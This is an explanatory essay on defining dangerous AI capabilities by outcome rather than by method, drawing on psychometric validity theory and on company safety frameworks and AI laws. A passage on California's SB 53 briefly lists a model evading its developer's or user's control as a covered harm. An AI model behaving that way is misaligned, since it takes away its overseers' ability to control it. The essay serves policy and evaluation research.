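# Why dangerous AI capabilities are usually defined by outcomes

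## Defining a capability by its result or by its method

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could lead to serious harm. Two standard examples are breaking into computer networks without human direction and guiding a person with little training through making a biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers test models for such capabilities, and the results affect whether a company releases a model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

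Testers and rule-makers usually define dangerous capabilities by outcome. A model has the capability if it can cause a particular harm, or help someone cause it, by any method. The alternative is to define a capability by process, meaning the method or kind of reasoning that produces the result. Suppose one model finds a flaw in a program because its training data described that flaw, and another finds it by working through the code. The two models have the same capability if it is defined by outcome, but not if it is defined by process, and their results may differ on a program that nobody has written about.

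Whether a decision about risk needs a capability defined by its result or by its method is less obvious than it looks, because decision-makers usually rely on test results beyond the exact conditions of the test. Psychologists faced the same problem long ago when they tested people, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

### The score and the construct

Test-makers in psychology and education call the attribute they want to measure, such as arithmetic skill, a construct, and they distinguish it from the test score. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick treats the score as one of many possible indicators of the construct. He rejects strict operationism, the view that the test defines the construct. Under that view, "arithmetic skill" would simply mean whatever the arithmetic test measures, so there would be no basis for calling a score misleading.

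Messick describes two ways in which a test score can misrepresent the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. The test can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct. It can also measure something unrelated to the construct, which makes it too hard for some people or too easy for others. For example, poor readers who know their history score too low on a history exam written in dense prose, and pupils who already know a famous passage score too high on a reading test based on it.

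A standing worry with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, is that a test may be easier for them than it should be. They are trained on so much published text that it may include the test questions. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben points out in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) that a tester may then be measuring recall of the answers instead of the skill.

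*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) divides the reasoning from a test result to a conclusion into stages. Its example is a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) made from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. "The system answers 15 of 20 questions correctly" is a measurement. "The system is proficient in competition-level algebra" is an evaluation, because it involves interpreting the score. "The system has human-level mathematical reasoning" is a claim that goes far beyond the 15 correct answers.

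### A table and a method

A capability could be defined as giving the right product of any two whole numbers from 1 to 99. There are 99 × 99 = 9,801 such problems. One system looks up each answer in a stored table of all 9,801. Another stores only the products of single digits and does long multiplication: it multiplies digit by digit, carries, shifts and adds. Both satisfy the definition and get full marks on any test made of these problems. But only the second can work out that 123 × 456 is 56,088, because the table has no entry for that problem.

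Under an outcome definition, a system has a capability if it gives an acceptable result on at least a fraction p of a set of tasks, D. Performance outside D doesn't count. Under a process definition, a system has the capability if it reaches its results by a particular procedure, M. For example, long multiplication works for numbers of any length, so anyone who knows that a system uses it can predict the system's results outside D. The system's results on D alone don't justify that prediction.

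Even someone who cares only about outcomes has to infer how a system will do on problems that weren't tested. A tester who picks 200 of the 9,801 problems at random and sees 200 right answers can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1.5 per cent, which still leaves room for nearly 150 wrong entries. Testing more of these problems can remove that uncertainty, but no number of two-digit problems can establish how the system will do on three-digit ones.

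The tester can find out which procedure is being used by setting a problem from outside D, looking at the working, or timing the answers. A look-up should take as long for 12 × 11 as for 87 × 96, while long multiplication takes longer when there are more carries. Messick lists similar evidence for human test-takers: thinking aloud, records of eye movements, response times for parts of a task, and correlations among part scores. He suggests that studying the processes behind the answers directly may provide the most illuminating evidence.

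Defining a capability by its method is not necessarily better than defining it by its result. A system that does long multiplication but drops a carry one time in five has the method but fails the outcome standard. In a shop where nobody buys more than 99 of any item and no item costs more than £99, a table of products up to 99 × 99 works as well as long multiplication and is probably faster.

### Kane and Messick

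Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, drew one of the standard versions of this distinction, between observable attributes and theoretical constructs. An observable attribute is a level of performance over some set of tasks, such as the 9,801 products, while a theoretical construct is an attribute that explains performance, such as a grasp of how multiplication works. To measure an observable attribute, a tester has to show that the questions were a fair sample and the marking was sound. For a theoretical construct, the tester must also defend the explanation, and Freiesleben notes that on Kane's account this typically takes a theory of how the construct relates to others.

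Messick (1992), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, makes a similar distinction in test design between task-driven and construct-driven assessment. He also distinguishes assessing a performance for its own sake from using it to judge competence. A task-driven designer chooses a performance that matters and scores it, while a construct-driven designer starts from the knowledge or skill, asks what behaviour would reveal it, and then chooses tasks that should bring out that behaviour. Messick (1994), in *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity*, adds that testers sometimes want the performance itself but more often use it to assess something else.

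The difference between judging a result and judging the method behind it matters in music. A pianist who has practised a piece for a year may play it note for note the same at a recital and in a sight-reading examination. The recital audience has come for the performance, so she was right to practise. In the examination, the same practice ruins the test, because the examiner wants to know how she would play a piece she has never seen.

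Kane and Messick disagree about how much evidence a modest claim needs. Under Kane's scheme, a tester who claims to measure only an observable attribute needs less evidence. Messick holds that construct validity, the evidence for what a score means, applies to every interpretation of a score, including those that involve no "theoretical construct", because people nearly always generalize a score beyond the tasks, settings and occasions of the test, and each generalization needs support.

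He concedes that reading skill does not contaminate a test if the tester wants only to predict some later performance that itself requires reading skill. This matters a good deal for outcome definitions, because it means that whether a method of reaching the right answer counts as cheating depends on what the tester is claiming. It is hard to object to a method that will also be available in the real situation.

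### How AI researchers took over the distinction

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explicitly favours outcomes in its scale for progress towards artificial general intelligence. One of its principles is to focus on capabilities, not processes, which means that "capability" refers to what a system can do, regardless of method. The scale ranks systems on that basis and does not require human-like thinking or consciousness.

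Other researchers use "capability" more loosely, and Salaudeen and colleagues offer a way to sort out what they mean. They separate a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on questions from a linear algebra textbook, from a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, which is abstract and needs indirect indicators. Their "construct" is narrower than the psychologists' general term and close to Kane's theoretical construct. Good results on Olympiad problems give fair support to a claim about accuracy on the textbook questions, since the skills overlap, but weak support to a claim of expert human reasoning, which also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking.

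Salaudeen and colleagues suggest asking of any claim about a system whether its object is a criterion or a construct, whether that object is the property the tester measured, and whether the argument relies on a construct along the way. For example, someone may predict a system's results on textbook problems directly from its Olympiad results, or may argue that the Olympiad results show mathematical reasoning and that this reasoning will enable the system to do well on textbook problems. Both arguments reach the same conclusion, but the second has an extra premise to defend. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the stronger the evidence has to be. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that a poor test of reasoning may still support a smaller claim.

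Their split does not exactly match the one between outcome and process. "Helps a novice to make a weapon" describes an outcome that could in principle be observed, but testers cannot measure it directly because no one is allowed to run the experiment to its end. Testing for an outcome can therefore require as many steps of inference as testing for an abstract construct.

Freiesleben asks what could give harder constructs, such as reasoning, a definite meaning when the test-taker is an LLM. He considers the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account, on which a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. This is the most demanding kind of process definition, because researchers would have to find reasoning inside the model. So far, those who study the internal workings of LLMs have mostly isolated mechanisms for narrow things, such as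 facts about Paris or the addition of numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, a paper by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark that Freiesleben cites, suggests that a model's method may be neither a lookup table nor a procedure taught in school.

His own choice is the nomological network ("nomological" means law-like), an idea that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. A construct gets its meaning from its place in a web of relations to tasks and to other constructs. For reasoning, Freiesleben borrows the web from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and one general factor at the top. The procedure runs as follows:

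- Set out the network before writing any test.
- Build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or completing a syllogism, and check that it covers the task and agrees with other benchmarks for the same task.
- Define the reasoning score as a weighted average of the task scores, and compare it across many models with scores for other capabilities. It should rise with working memory and show no relation to emotional intelligence.
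- Where the data and the network disagree, revise the benchmarks or the network.

A theory of arithmetic ability would predict that skill with two-digit products goes together with skill at addition, three-digit products and perhaps spotting mistakes in someone else's working. The stored table would score perfectly on two-digit products and zero on the rest, which is good reason to conclude that it lacks arithmetic ability. This conclusion doesn't require inspecting the system's internals. It still rests entirely on outcomes, but on many more of them, compared with the pattern the theory predicted.

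Borsboom objects that correlations are never enough, however large. Freiesleben answers that a causal structure, if one exists, would produce correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. A more practical difficulty is that the network comes from a theory of human minds. Some studies suggest that LLMs score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the theory would not predict, and no single observation can settle whether the test or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is a young field, though he allows that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in LLMs than in people. That would be a problem for risk assessment, because the network is useful for predicting untested abilities from tested ones, and those predictions fail if abilities that are correlated in people are not correlated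 in models.

### What a decision about risk depends on

Testers of AI models use "capability" to mean what a model can do when given a proper chance to succeed, and "propensity" to mean what it tends to do in ordinary use. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent letter but refuse nearly every request for one. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance with prompts, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Poor elicitation lowers a model's score without changing its capability. A proxy test is a safe and feasible test that stands in for a harmful outcome nobody can stage. A transcript is the record of a model's reasoning, actions and tool calls during a test. It is the closest thing testers have to a pupil's written working, although the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer.

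When a company is deciding whether to release a particular model next week, the outcome is enough if its tests cover the tasks that matter under conditions like those of real use. A criminal can use a working answer even if the model took it from a look-up table, so waiting for proof of "genuine" understanding before acting would not protect anyone. The company does need to know whether the model relied on a table or a method if it wants to predict how the model will cope with targets unlike any in the test, or how far the next model is from succeeding, because only a method carries over.

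Proxy tests blur the distinction between defining a capability by its result and defining it by its method. A tester who uses one is like an examiner who may set only two-digit arithmetic problems but has to decide whether a student can do three-digit ones. The harm can be defined without specifying how the model produces it, but inferring the harm from the proxy requires some assumption about what carries over. The proxy overstates the danger if the model passed by looking up answers, and understates it if the model had the method but failed through a slip such as a dropped carry. In the second case, a little more elicitation might be enough for the model to pass.

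## How safety frameworks and laws word their capability thresholds

AI companies use their definitions of dangerous capabilities in safety frameworks, which are published policies on when a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published early frameworks in late 2023. By June 2025 more than a dozen developers had one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time also included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

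Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of capability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. The Forum describes this as an "if-then" rule: if a model can do a certain thing, the company must protect it in a certain way before going further. The wording of the "if" therefore determines when the company has to act.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of risk the company tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

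### One threshold in four parts

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The comparison is with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The definition has four parts:

- The actor is a novice, which OpenAI takes to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background.
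- The baseline, meaning what the actor would have without the model, is the set of tools available in 2021.
- The contribution is meaningful counterfactual assistance. "Counterfactual" means that the help has to make a difference: the novice gets somewhere with the model that he or she would not have reached without it.
- The result is a biological or chemical threat of a kind that already exists.

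None of these parts requires the model to understand biology, reason about it or have an original idea. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet new legal requirements, gives examples of the relevant help. They include accurate and detailed information, similar to what a specialist would provide in person, that lets a non-specialist solve problems as they come up. This wording describes what the novice receives without specifying how the model produces it.

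Changing any one part changes which models count as dangerous. A threshold based on helping people with no technical background would take a more capable model to reach, because they need more help. A threshold based on helping experts make known weapons might also be hard to reach, because some experts could manage without the model and would gain little from it. OpenAI's Critical level changes both the actor and the result. It covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to the agents in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A model also reaches the Critical level if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without a human.

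The result in the High definition is creating a threat, which stops short of an attack. If the definition required a successful attack, the novice would have to complete more steps, and a model could help greatly with the early ones without reaching the threshold.

The contribution is the vaguest part, because OpenAI doesn't put a number on "meaningful". Raising a novice's chance of success from 1 per cent to 2 per cent doubles it, but whether that is meaningful is a matter of judgement. OpenAI could have used a score on graduate-level biology questions instead, which would be more exact and easier to measure. But that would be a threshold for knowledge, and someone would still have to show that a model with this knowledge helps novices make weapons.

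### Fixed and moving baselines

The 2021 baseline predates the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so a novice in the comparison has search engines and textbooks but no modern chatbot. As time passes, the comparison includes more of what AI has added since 2021, so a new model can reach the High level even if it adds nothing to what people already get from a rival's model.

A company could instead compare each model with whatever is available on the day of its release. As an invented example, suppose that 5 per cent of novices can complete a safe laboratory exercise using the tools of 2021, that each new generation of models adds 8 percentage points, and that the company's threshold is an improvement of 20 points. The third generation crosses the threshold if it is compared with the 2021 baseline, because 29 per cent of novices succeed with it. But no model crosses the threshold if each is compared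 with the previous generation, even though the tenth brings the success rate to 85 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

The Forum also lists difficulties with a fixed baseline. It could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and companies may find it hard to keep to without common industry standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If better laboratory kits came on the market after 2021, novices would do better today even without a chatbot, and a strict comparison with 2021 would attribute the kits' effect to the model.

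Companies have chosen different baselines for judging their models. In 2025, according to the Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when assessing a model before safeguards. Microsoft's baseline included currently available tools, including models anyone can download, and Amazon compared its models with other public research and existing tools.

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, but its response depends partly on what competitors do. The company may reduce its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. According to the Forum, OpenAI then has to confirm that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

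Meta seems to have changed the baseline against which it compares its models. The Forum understood Meta's 2025 framework to count other advanced AI models among the tools that people already had. Its replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers outcomes that people cannot bring about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Under this wording, a rival's release no longer reduces the added risk attributed to Meta's own model.

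### The wording at four companies

OpenAI was still using its 2025 thresholds in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that the company's model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Much of that document dates back to 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

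Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are named CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

The table paraphrases the thresholds for weapons and for AI research, the two areas in which the companies are easiest to compare.

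| Company and version | Chemical and biological weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, 15 April 2025 | High: enables novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: enables experts to develop highly dangerous novel threats, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a human. | High: has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: fully automates AI research. |
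| Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | CB-1: gives people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. CB-2: gives more capable groups significant help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. | Doubles the rate of AI progress. |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. | Speeds up AI development substantially compared with historical rates. |
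| Meta, version 2, successor to the framework of February 2025 | Contributes substantially to a scenario in which small, less skilled groups succeed at complex laboratory work, or in which skilled groups produce high-impact or novel agents. | Contributes substantially to a scenario in which new capabilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them. |

All four companies define the weapons threshold by who gets help and what that help lets them do. Google DeepMind's wording is the most general because it refers to expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. This wording is hard to apply without estimating how likely an attack is.

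The thresholds for AI research concern how fast a company improves its own models, and involve no attacker or victim. Companies worry about this speed because new dangers could appear faster than anyone can deal with them. One sign that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level is that it is a superhuman research scientist. The other is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

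"Superhuman research scientist" is the entry in the table that comes closest to describing a mind. OpenAI treats it as a leading indicator, a sign that comes before the speed-up, and treats faster development of new model generations as a lagging one. Using both is sensible because a company that waited for the speed-up would learn of the danger only after it had lasted several months, and relying on the description alone would require agreement on what makes a scientist superhuman.

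Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the speed of progress, while OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold increase, so Anthropic's is lower if the two companies measure progress in the same way. Anthropic clarified its definition in version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, after readers found the original wording unclear. Defining the capability by speed avoids arguments about whether a model is creative. But a laboratory also makes faster progress when it buys more chips or hires more people, so it has to work out how much of the speed-up came from AI.

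OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds don't specify an actor or a baseline year. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. It reaches the Critical level if, with suitable tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies given only a broad goal. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI restored an actor to the wording of the corresponding High tier, which refers to the help a model gives small organizations.

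The word "novel" describes the result rather than the model's method, even though it excludes a model that only repeats what it has read. A tester can check whether an attack strategy already exists in published records without knowing how the model thought of it. A definition can therefore rule out memorized answers by requiring a result that could not have been memorized, much like asking the system with the stored multiplication table for a three-digit product.

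### The Forum's four types of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) sorts thresholds into four types. One type, the compute threshold, is a set amount of computing power used in training. Computing power is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less, and a large model may be harmless. The Forum considers compute thresholds useful at best as a first filter.

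A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of a harm. Aviation regulators set such limits, for example on the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and they can estimate that chance from long records of failures. AI developers have no such records, and they also have to predict how people will use a general-purpose system. The Forum thinks risk thresholds would offer a more direct basis for decisions if reliable estimates became available.

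Capability thresholds are the most common type. Capabilities indicate danger better than computing power does, and they are easier to measure than risk. But capability thresholds can leave out factors that matter after release, such as who uses the model and what protections society has.

The Forum uses the term "outcome-based" only for a fourth type, for which it cites Meta. A company using this approach lists the outcomes it considers intolerable, describes scenarios in which someone could misuse a model to produce them, and tests whether its model could make any of these scenarios possible.

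This vocabulary is a little confusing, because most capability thresholds also define a capability by its outcome. The Forum's own example of a capability threshold is a system that can give clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. This describes what the system produces and allows any method of producing it. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry is also a capability threshold in the Forum's scheme, even though its definition extends to the creation of a weapon. The Forum's distinction has more to do with where the analysis starts. A company setting a capability threshold starts by asking what the model can do, while one setting an outcome-based threshold starts with a catastrophe and works back to the model.

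In its later report, the Forum groups the thresholds differently, by when a company uses them. The company first asks whether a model has an "enabling capability", one that could lead to extreme harm without extra safeguards. If so, it asks whether the safeguards are good enough for release or further training. The Forum also calls the standard for this second decision an "outcome-focused threshold", so a company can define a capability by outcomes and then use "outcome" again for the risk that remains after safeguards.

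The Forum's examples of enabling capabilities include both OpenAI's thresholds and Meta's "PhD level proficiency in biology", but the two differ in kind. Proficiency in biology is a construct, and linking it to a weapon takes a further argument. A model with PhD-level knowledge could be useless to novices because it can't explain anything in words they understand. Another model could guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure even if it would fail a doctoral examination.

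### Meta's chain from catastrophe to test

Meta calls its approach "outcomes-led" and sets it out in four steps:

1. Identify a catastrophic outcome.
2. Describe one or more threat scenarios, each a path by which the outcome could come about.
3. Work out which capabilities would enable a model to contribute to the scenario.
4. Evaluate how far a particular model could contribute.

Meta starts with outcomes because they change less than models do. An outcome qualifies only if testers can simulate a plausible path to it, its harm would be catastrophic, people cannot bring it about with existing tools, and its effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI uses nearly the same list to choose which kinds of capability to track, and acknowledges Meta's influence, but adds that the capability must be measurable. This is reasonable for a testing programme, but it can exclude dangers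 that nobody has found a way to measure.

One outcome Meta lists is the spread of known, medium-impact chemical or biological weapons to people with low or moderate skills. In one scenario leading to it, a small group of such people gains enough scientific ability to succeed at complex laboratory work. Meta's examples of enabling capabilities for this outcome include graduate-level knowledge of biology, biochemistry and chemistry, doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant speciality, and the ability to summarize technical information for non-experts.

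The chain therefore begins with an event in the world and ends with knowledge and skills. In the terms of Salaudeen and colleagues, the last links look much more like constructs than like criteria that a tester can measure directly. A model's score on a biology exam supports a claim about its knowledge, which supports a claim about what it could do for a small group, which in turn supports a claim about the weapon. Each step could fail, and Meta acknowledges that the path to a catastrophe is often extremely complex and depends on many things besides the model.

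In its cybersecurity chain, the outcomes include the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software, resulting in large-scale casualties or financial loss. More specifically, the scenario is that the model makes it significantly cheaper or faster to find flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, on average. The enabling capability is the ability to find and exploit flaws reliably in complex, real-world code. Testers can observe this directly by giving the model real code in a closed environment, so the argument needs fewer steps than in biology, where nobody can safely run a test to its end.

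Meta monitors enabling capabilities during development but does not base its decisions on them alone. If a model does well on them, Meta evaluates it more closely. For example, once a model can write code to a certain standard, Meta would typically test it for cybersecurity risks. The closer evaluations can include uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people can achieve, and red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of the model.

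Meta sets its thresholds by how much a model could contribute to a whole scenario. It rates a model High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any of the scenarios. It rates a model Critical if developing it further could substantially contribute to one, or if releasing it could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned form of release. It rates all other models "moderate or lower".

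"Substantially" and "uniquely" set very different standards. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and either model would be enough for a group to make a weapon. Both models contribute substantially, but neither uniquely enables the group, because the group could have used the other. The Forum used the "uniquely enable" standard when it described outcome-based thresholds in February 2025. Meta's current High level is easier to reach, and so more cautious.

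### Harm and computing power in the law

Company safety frameworks came before the laws. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, they served as a foundation for laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. All three laws use computing power to determine which models or developers they cover, but they differ more in how they describe the harm.

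| Law | Which models it covers | What harm counts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and some smaller models derived from them | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage |
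| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | General-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Significant effects on the EU market, including through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, that can spread widely |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

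California uses computing power to decide which developers have duties, and it defines those duties in terms of harm. The harm must come from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a risk of such harm, but the legislature left the wording of the thresholds to them.

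California's law also has a baseline. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a large AI model. New books and websites can expand this baseline, but the output of other chatbots doesn't count. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's would give the same answer.

The EU AI Act departs from the usual practice of defining dangerous capabilities by outcome. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition mentions no harm, actor or task, and its standard changes as the technology advances, so a model that qualifies today might not if its developer released it five years from now. To make the definition workable, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used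 more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer of such a model can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

Harm becomes relevant at the next stage, when the developer of a covered model must assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, asks them to define their own systemic risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, though developers may add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's present level. Developers therefore end up using the same kind of capability threshold that their own frameworks already had.

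OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the California law and the EU Code, defines severe harm to include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses. The corresponding figures in its *Preparedness Framework* are thousands of deaths or grave injuries and hundreds of billions of dollars. The much lower figures did not change the capability threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Tier 2 in the *Frontier Governance Framework* has almost exactly the same wording as the High level in the *Preparedness Framework*. Both describe a model that gives novices meaningful counterfactual assistance, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats.

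## Why harm is used to define dangerous capabilities

Most of these thresholds specify a harm and leave open how a model would cause it. Regulators in other fields have long had to choose between setting a result and prescribing a method. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a summary of a workshop of US regulators and researchers, defines a performance standard as a rule that specifies the required outcome and lets each firm decide how to achieve it. A design standard specifies what the firm must do. For example, a limit on the pollution from a car's exhaust is a performance standard, while a rule that every car must have a certain filter is a design standard.

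In practice, rules fall on a spectrum between the two. A rule against injuries from plane crashes would leave manufacturers almost complete freedom. A rule that an aircraft must have enough engine power to reach cruising altitude quickly is still about performance, but it gives them less freedom. Capability thresholds vary in the same way. A threshold of "contributes to mass casualties" can be met in more ways than one of "finds flaws in real-world code".

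Performance standards are an imperfect comparison for AI capability thresholds. A performance standard lets a firm choose how to reach a good result, and its main economic advantage is that the firm can look for the cheapest way. A capability threshold describes a bad result that a model, or someone misusing it, could reach in different ways. Cost savings are therefore not among the reasons to define a dangerous capability by its outcome, though they may be a reason to let companies choose their own safeguards.

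### The arguments for starting from the harm

The simplest argument is that victims suffer the same harm however it comes about. If an attack shuts down a hospital's computers, the patients are just as badly off whether the model devised the method or copied it from a published report. This argument reflects an ethical view that judges actions by their effects on people's welfare. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) say that limits on the likelihood and severity of harm draw most strongly on the principle of utility, because they focus on outcomes rather than processes.

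If two models can do equal harm to a hospital, that is a good reason to call both dangerous, but not to protect against them in the same way. The amount of harm may be enough to judge past attacks, but a company also has to make decisions about future ones, and how a model attacks affects both how likely the next attack is and what would prevent it. A hospital can protect itself from a model that depends on a well-known flaw by updating its software, but if the model can find new flaws, the update only helps until it finds another.

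Another argument, which Meta gives, is that outcomes change less than models do. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and Nash describe saw a similar advantage in performance standards, which can accommodate new technology and new hazards in ways that prescriptive standards generally cannot. For example, Hammurabi's rule about solid walls would also apply to reinforced concrete.

Meta's revisions give a rough test of this argument. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the cybersecurity outcomes from Meta's 2025 framework. One was the fully automated compromise of a corporate network protected by the best current practices, such as multi-factor authentication. In Meta's second version, the corresponding outcome is a substantially easier or cheaper cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial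 loss, and the target's security only has to be typical of its kind. But Meta kept its benchmark for finding software flaws, which is a month's work by human experts.

Outcomes can therefore go out of date too, especially if their wording refers to the defences in use at the time. The new wording will probably last longer because it is closer to the harm and doesn't refer to any particular security practice. Meta also accepts that its list may change as models develop new capabilities or new kinds of attackers appear.

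Another advantage of a rule about results is that people can apply it without agreeing on whether AI models reason or understand. Two scientists who disagree about whether a language model understands chemistry can still agree on whether the novices who used it completed a laboratory exercise. A regulator who had to establish that a model "truly understands" virology would need to resolve a question that philosophers still dispute, and a company could always argue that its model was only imitating understanding.

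An outcome definition does need agreement on other words, such as OpenAI's "meaningful". Jackson and colleagues warn that companies can easily reinterpret such words as models improve. But people can settle what counts as significant by choosing a number, as some companies have done, whereas nobody has a comparable number for understanding. Magic, which develops AI for writing software, refers in its cybersecurity threshold to a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs. OpenAI's first framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key cyber tasks, though the company later removed that figure.

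Finally, outsiders can often check a result more easily than a mental process. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's exhaust without seeing the manufacturer's software. Checking a claim about how a model reasons may require access to its internal workings and a theory of what to look for there.

This advantage is greatest when the result happens often and someone can measure it. Several participants in the workshop made this point by comparing smokestacks, which inspectors can monitor continuously, with nuclear accidents and other rare catastrophes, which regulators have to predict. The predictions come from models that include assumptions about the process. For example, anyone building a computer model of a burning building has to assume how people will behave when they hear the alarm. AI catastrophes are also rare and have to be predicted, so testers who start from an outcome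 may still make assumptions about how it would happen.

Outsiders also need access to a version of the AI model without safeguards. Meta typically assesses such a version, but an outsider may have only the public product. If that product refuses a request, the outsider learns something about the safeguards but very little about what the model could do without them.

### The logical form of a capability claim

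An outcome definition can be stated more exactly. A model M has the capability for an outcome O if there is some elicitation e, within a budget B, for which:

**P(O | M, e) − P(O | baseline) ≥ d**

The first term is the probability that an actor brings about O using the model, elicited by method e. The second is the probability that the same actor brings about O with the same time and money but without the model. The smallest increase that counts is d. If 3 per cent of novices succeed without the model, 15 per cent succeed with it, and d is 10 percentage points, the model has the capability because the increase of 12 points exceeds d.

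Each part prevents a particular mistake:

- Without the budget, the definition would cover almost every model, because somebody with unlimited time and computing power could keep training a weak model until it became a strong one.
- Without the baseline, a model would get the credit for an expert who already knew the answer and typed it into the prompt. Koessler and colleagues borrow a test from law for this purpose: but for the model, would the harm have occurred?
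- The increase d is in percentage points because a relative increase can mislead. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The formula doesn't mention how the model produces its output, so any internal process that raises the probability enough will satisfy the definition.

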